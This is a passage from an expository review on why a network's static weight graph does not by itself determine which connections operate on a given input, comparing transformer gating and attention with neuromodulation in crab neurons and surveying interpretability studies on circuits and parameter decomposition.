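A static weight graph gives each pair of units one number, but the influence of one unit on another also depends on another quantity, such as the level of a neuromodulator, the value of a gate or an attention score. Because that quantity varies substantially across ordinary inputs, the graph alone doesn't determine which influences operate on a given input. The crab's LPG neuron, the gates of a feed-forward layer and the heads that complete "Aunt Sally" all seem to support this argument.

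The strength of this conclusion depends on whether "underdetermine" means that the graph is incomplete or that it is conditional. A graph is *incomplete* if two networks could share it and still respond differently to the same input. A graph is *conditional* if it and its units' response rules together determine the response to every input, but which connections have an effect depends on the input.

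The small network with hidden units P and Q illustrates both problems. Its weights are (1, 1) into P, (1, −1) into Q, and 1 from each of them to the output. If P and Q pass on their total input, the output is always 2x₁, so the input (1, 2) gives 2. If they are ReLUs, the same weights and input give 3, so the weights alone are incomplete. Even when we know that the units are ReLUs, the graph is conditional, because the input selects one of four sets of effective weights. Linear networks have neither problem. Ostojic and Fusi (2023) explain in *The computational role of structure in neural activity and connectivity* that the arrangement of a linear network's input and output weights fully specifies how it turns inputs into outputs.

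### Indirect routes and extra nodes

Some of the information that seems to be missing from a weight graph is in its indirect routes. In *Unifying Dynamical Systems and Graph Theory to Mechanistically Understand Computation*, Sharma, Goodman and Akarca (2026) trained small recurrent networks to average groups of noisy inputs over five time steps. The best solution links each input only to the outputs for its own group. The weights between hidden units correlated only weakly with this pattern (0.24). The correlation rose to 0.99 when Sharma and colleagues added up all the routes a signal could take from input to output in the time available, discounting longer routes.

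The low figure is partly to be expected, because hidden units come in no particular order and there is little reason for their weights to line up with the groups. The high figure is more informative, because it shows that fixed weights can contain a pattern that isn't visible in any single edge. But averaging needs the same map for every input. In another version of the task, the networks had to multiply group averages, so the effect of each average depended on the value of another. No single map can be right for every input to such a task, yet the routes still correlated at 0.92 with the expected map. Sharma and colleagues also note that a network's output can be insensitive to an input that contains only noise, even though a route from that input exists. Derivatives can show this insensitivity, whereas routes through fixed weights show only how a signal could travel.

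Another way to defend the static graph is to add the modulator or gate as a node. The larger graph then has to represent multiplication, and ordinary edges can do this if the units have curved responses:

xy = ¼(x + y)² − ¼(x − y)²

Let x be the signal and y the gate. One hidden unit receives both with weights of (1, 1), the other with weights of (1, −1), and each squares its total. Weights of ¼ and −¼ to the output then give exactly x times y. If x is 3 and y is 2, the output is 6.25 − 0.25 = 6. If y is −2 instead, the output is −6. Every edge has one fixed weight, and no edge acts on another edge.

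A graph with one number per pair of units can therefore describe a gate if it includes extra units, and the three-way array of a bilinear layer can describe one too. But even with a complete description, the influence of x on the output still depends on the input, because it equals y, which is 2 in one case and −2 in the other.

In a brain, we also need to know which nodes to add and how they behave. To include the peptide that makes LPG oscillate, we must add equations for LPG's ion channels to the graph, as well as an edge from the neuron that releases the peptide. Gomez-Marin (2021), in *Promisomics and the Short-Circuiting of Mind*, doubts that the list of additions would ever end. Hormones, gut microbes, muscles and the environment all influence brain activity, so he asks whether we would have to map them too, and argues that good theory depends on leaving details out. This is a fair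 objection to the hope that more mapping alone will produce understanding, but a weaker objection to adding any particular node, because an experimenter can test whether that node improves predictions.

### What the input settles

In a transformer, the weights, architecture and text together determine every gate and attention score, so anyone who has all three can calculate them. A dopamine level, by contrast, is an additional fact about a brain. If we know the architecture, a language model's weights underdetermine its computation only in the sense that the computation also depends on the text. Similarly, a computer program's code contains every branch, but which one runs depends on the data.

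It is also possible to calculate something without understanding it. The weights and the prompt determined that Haiku would attend to "Sally", but Kamath and colleagues still had to decompose the attention scores to find out why. This is a problem of analysis, so further measurement of the model would not help.

A connectome leaves out constants such as each neuron's gain, though Beiran and Litwin-Kumar showed that recordings from a few neurons can sometimes supply them. Even with all the constants, knowing the stimulus wouldn't be enough to predict the response, which also depends on hunger, arousal and recent events. A researcher would also need the current chemical state, or a model accurate enough to calculate it from the animal's history. Gomez-Marin adds that biologists know of many cases in which one circuit serves different functions or different circuits serve the same function.

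### How much the variation matters

If an attention head's pattern hardly changes between texts, its average can replace it, and the head has a static edge. Hassid, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?*, replaced the attention patterns of several pretrained models with averages over many inputs. Replacing every pattern reduced performance on six tasks by only 8 per cent on average, and replacing half of the patterns made little or no difference. But better models lost more performance than weaker ones, which suggests that they relied more on patterns that change.

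In *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?*, Li, Tai and colleagues (2026) took a half-trained model with 144 attention heads and 124 million parameters and fixed the patterns of the 36 heads whose attention varied least between texts. They replaced each pattern with its average, approximated by a preference for certain positions and distances, and continued training. This raised the model's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by 0.77 per cent. Fixing half the heads raised it by 2.5 per cent. In a model with a billion parameters, the increases were 0.5 and 2.0 per cent.

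These heads still copy different content from different texts, but their edges, A_ij W_OV, no longer depend on the text. Fixing a quarter of the heads between 25 and 60 per cent of the way through training worsened performance by about 0.7 per cent, but doing so after training had finished worsened it by 8.2 per cent. So the finished model was using some of the variation in even its steadiest heads, although it could have learned to do without it. Choosing the same number of heads at random from each layer nearly doubled the effect.

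A more drastic experiment shows which tasks need attention patterns that change with the input. In *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025) trained models in which every head had a fixed, random attention pattern. In other models, they froze the query and key weights at their random starting values, but attention still varied with the text because the queries and keys did.

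| Task | Standard model | Random query and key weights | Random fixed pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the value paired with a key | 100% | 97% | 11% |
| Chain several such lookups | 100% | 97% | 49% |
| Add two ten-digit numbers | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| Judge whether a review is positive | 91% | 91% | 93% |

A fixed attention pattern is probably enough for ten-digit addition because the digits to be added together are always the same distance apart, whereas in a lookup the matching key can be anywhere. Ordinary text evidently contains enough lookup-like tasks for this to matter, since perplexity on Wikipedia articles was about 16 for the standard model, 22 with random query and key weights, and 42 with fixed patterns.

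The models with random query and key weights also show that reading weights one matrix at a time can be misleading. Dong and colleagues found that these models formed induction heads because the rest of the network learned to use the random matrices, but someone who examined only the matrices that control attention would see random numbers.

A graph can also change more than the computation does. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) gave five models a copying task in which they had to predict D after "A B C D … A B C". They drew the tokens from different frequency bands, some common and some rare, and extracted 75 circuits. Circuits for different bands had different edges, and those for rare tokens were larger. But the edges found only in one band's circuits also improved performance on the other bands. In every model except the smallest, a core of edges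 shared by most bands recovered at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance. The researchers call this mismatch "phantom specialization".

To check whether the tests could detect a real difference, Bayat Makou and colleagues also trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and answer from memory after another. Direct interventions showed that six of the models used different components for the two rules, and the circuit tests detected the difference. This makes the copying result good evidence that different circuits can implement one computation. The study did not test for differences between token positions or between signals inside a component, so it doesn't rule them out. The groups of graphs that ACC++ found in GPT-2 differ partly in such signals, so the two results are compatible.

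The amount of variation also depends on what counts as a unit. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) extracted a circuit for each of 1,000 examples of six tasks in five models, keeping the highest-scoring 10 per cent of units. They then measured the share of each circuit made up of units that appeared in at least half of the circuits for that task. The median share was 89 per cent when the units were attention heads and whole feed-forward blocks, but 4 per cent when they were individual feed-forward neurons.

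The stable graphs were barely specific to their tasks. Removing a task's own circuit of heads and blocks lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit. Those circuits probably recur because they consist mostly of parts the model needs for every task. Neuron circuits were much more task-specific but varied greatly between examples.

If the variation falls into a few types, a short list of graphs could replace the single static one. GPT-2's graphs for the sentences about John and Mary split into two groups by the order of the names, so two graphs might cover most of them. We would still need a rule that uses the input to choose between the two. Skifstad and colleagues found similar Jacobians in early and late layers, which suggests that some parts of a model need fewer graphs than others.

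### Reading the weights directly

Since a trained model's weights are complete apart from the input, some researchers study the weights first and bring in the input afterwards. This is easiest in a bilinear layer. *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024) describes how to break such a layer into eigenvectors. For each output, the layer's three-way array reduces to a symmetric matrix, whose eigenvectors v_k and eigenvalues λ_k give

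y = Σ_k λ_k (v_k · x)²

For y = x₁x₂, the eigenvectors are (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2, with eigenvalues of ½ and −½. These are the two squaring units from the example above, so we can find them from the weights alone.

The weights determine which directions can affect the output and whether each raises or lowers it, but how much each contributes also depends on the input. At the input (3, 2), the two contributions are 6.25 and −0.25, and at (3, −2) they are 0.25 and −6.25. If an input is at right angles to an eigenvector, that eigenvector contributes nothing, however large its eigenvalue.

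*Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability* (2024) applied the approach to layers trained on various tasks and found that the layers had low rank, so a few eigenvectors accounted for most of their behavior. The study also reported that bilinear layers perform only slightly worse than SwiGLU layers. But many current models use SwiGLU, and the method doesn't cover attention.

Parameter decomposition works with ordinary architectures. It splits a model's weights into simple parts that add up to the original. Singular value decomposition does this too, but *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) points out that it handles one layer at a time and can't separate mechanisms in superposition. (In superposition, a network stores more features or mechanisms than it has dimensions to keep apart.)

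Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) decomposed a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. They wrote each weight matrix as a sum of parts u_c v_cᵀ, each of which reads the input along v_c and writes along u_c. A matrix can have more parts than rows or columns. A second network learns to predict how much each part matters at each token, on a scale from 0 to 1. Training favours parts that rarely matter. It also requires that removing the unimportant parts, fully or partly and in any combination, has little effect on the output. The procedure enforces this by trying random combinations and searching for the most damaging ones.

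The requirement about combinations rules out decompositions that work perfectly on each text in the training data but reveal nothing about the model. Without it, someone could invent a separate part for every text, choose it to produce the right output alone, and declare all the other parts unimportant for that text. This decomposition fails once the other parts can be restored in any combination, because they interfere with the output. If the parts are real, combining those that explain one text with those that explain another should also still work for both texts.

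The decomposition used about 10,000 parts, of which an average of 205, or about 2 per cent, mattered at any one token. The weights fix the set of parts, and which of them matter depends on the text. Someone with only the weights could study what each part reads and writes, but would need to run the model to find out which parts it uses on a given text.

Attention scores can be split into contributions from pairs of one query part and one key part, much as they can be split into contributions from pairs of features. Each pair has a fixed strength in each head, which depends on the distance between the tokens. Bushnaq and colleagues found one pair that interacts strongly at short distances in several heads. Its query part mattered at 97 per cent of tokens and its key part at almost all of them. Subtracting the pair's contribution from the scores removed the heads' attention to recent tokens.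 In this case, what the heads do on any text can almost be predicted from the fixed weights. Another pair links forms of the verb "to be" with an earlier "it", and matters only if the text contains both.

Editing the parts can also change the model's behavior predictably. By changing the output of a single part, the researchers made the model complete many kinds of emoticon as a surprised face. They chose this task because it suited the method, and ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples did better.

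The decomposition is only approximate. Running the model with just the parts that mattered at each token raised its prediction loss from 2.71 to 2.94, about the level the original model reached after 12 per cent of its training. A longer search for damaging combinations of supposedly unimportant parts found some that destroyed the output. It is therefore uncertain whether explanations of how the model processes single texts will combine into an explanation of the whole model.

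The same weights can be split into parts in many ways. The 2 × 2 identity matrix splits into a part that acts along (1, 0) and a part that acts along (0, 1), or equally well into parts that act along (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) reduce this freedom by tying each part to the activation features it reads or writes. They demonstrated their method on Qwen-3-8B.

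### Several graphs for one input

The graph for a single input also depends on which variables we use to describe the activity. Suppose two units have activities a = 3 and b = 1, and the output is 2a. A graph of these units has one edge to the output, which contributes 6. We could also describe the activity by its sum, s = 4, and its difference, d = 2. Since 2a = s + d, the graph of s and d has two edges, which contribute 4 and 2. Both graphs are exact, and they give the same result for every intervention once we translate it between the two sets of variables, so they describe the same mechanism.

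Other alternative explanations of the same network contradict each other. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to test every possible circuit, and they found 85 that computed XOR perfectly by themselves. For each circuit, they found an average of 536 ways to interpret the units as logic gates, such as AND and OR, that fitted the activity. That makes about 45,000 explanations, most of them incompatible. Larger networks had more explanations, and networks that had to compute several functions at once had fewer.

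Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, found something similar in GPT-2. They searched for a circuit that, with every other edge set to zero, could still choose the right name in sentences like the one about John and Mary. They then searched again with a penalty for reusing the first circuit's edges. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges and shared only 96, yet both chose the right name every time.

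They conclude that the model supports the task through many distinct mechanisms that have few edges in common. This may be right, but the full model may not use every circuit that can do the task alone. When the researchers removed the first circuit, accuracy fell to 46 per cent, where guessing would give 50. The remaining network still contained 1,193 of the second circuit's edges. Either the 96 missing edges were essential to the second circuit, or the rest of the network interfered with it. Either way, we can't infer what the second circuit contributes to the intact model from its perfect score in isolation.

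The circuit found can depend more on the method than on the task. Li and Subramani compared circuits of heads and blocks found using two ways of scoring importance. For the same task, the two methods' circuits had a Jaccard index of only 0.23, whereas the circuits that one of the methods found for two different tasks had an average index of 0.56.

What a graph freezes or leaves out also matters. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), for example, limits its attribution graphs to the 7,500 most influential features. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) examined autoencoders that keep only the highest-scoring features. If a graph freezes the list of active features, it can't show an intervention switching on a feature that was just below the cutoff. Recomputing which features were active made the graph's predictions of their activity far more accurate.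 In one test, however, the more accurate activities were worse at predicting the model's behaviour.

Méloux and colleagues ask whether we need a unique explanation at all. Any explanation that lets us predict or control a model may be good enough if that is our aim. But current tests are too weak to show which algorithm the model runs, and choosing the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem because many are equally simple.

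Despite this non-uniqueness, effective connectivity in a transformer is fully determined once we specify two units, an input, an intervention and what may respond to it. In the XOR network, for example, silencing a particular unit on a particular input always has the same effect. The non-uniqueness comes from how we choose the units, which effects we leave out and what we say the remaining ones compute. An input-conditioned graph is therefore not the only one that could supply what the static graph lacks, but its edges can still describe the effect of a stated intervention correctly or incorrectly.

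### How far the three mechanisms are alike

Neuromodulation, gating and attention can all change the effect of a connection whose structure stays fixed. They differ in most other ways.

| | Neuromodulation | Gating in a feed-forward layer | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Under a second to minutes | Within the processing of one token | Within the processing of one token |
| Persistence | Can outlast the event that caused it | Ends with the token | Each new token gets its own pattern, though earlier keys and values remain available |
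| Specificity | Any cell with the right receptor, with effects that differ between cells | One hidden unit, or one expert | One pair of positions in one head |
| Source | Other cells, or hormones in the blood | The vector at the same position | The vectors at both positions and at competing ones |

The difference in persistence matters most for the argument about static graphs. Blood from crabs that had eaten an hour earlier changed how their ganglion responded to a peptide. A transformer has no such hidden state. If it reads the same text twice, it computes the same gates and attention patterns, apart from rounding errors. An instruction at the start of a prompt can act somewhat like a lingering modulator, because it affects connections thousands of tokens later. But a researcher can see the instruction in the input, and it has an effect only if later tokens attend to it, directly or through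 other tokens.

Neuromodulators can also do more than scale a signal. Gly1-SIFamide gives the LPG neuron a new oscillation, whereas a gate or an attention weight only multiplies what a fixed matrix computes. But attention is far more selective. An attention head can strengthen the link between two words without strengthening their neighbours' links, while dopamine reaches every cell with a suitable receptor. The head must also divide a fixed total weight among its sources. A modulator can strengthen many connections at once without having to weaken others.

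The comparison fails most clearly on what counts as a connection. A synapse joins two particular neurons and remains when the animal turns to something else, whereas an attention edge joins two positions in a text that exist only while the model is processing it. In a text of 1,000 tokens, a head can connect about 500,000 pairs of positions, and it uses the same OV matrix for all of them. The static weight graph has no nodes for these positions, so an input-conditioned graph of a transformer can differ from it in both its nodes and its edge strengths. Among the artificial networks described here, those in which one network sets the gains of another match neuromodulation more closely, because they keep the same units and change how strongly those units respond.
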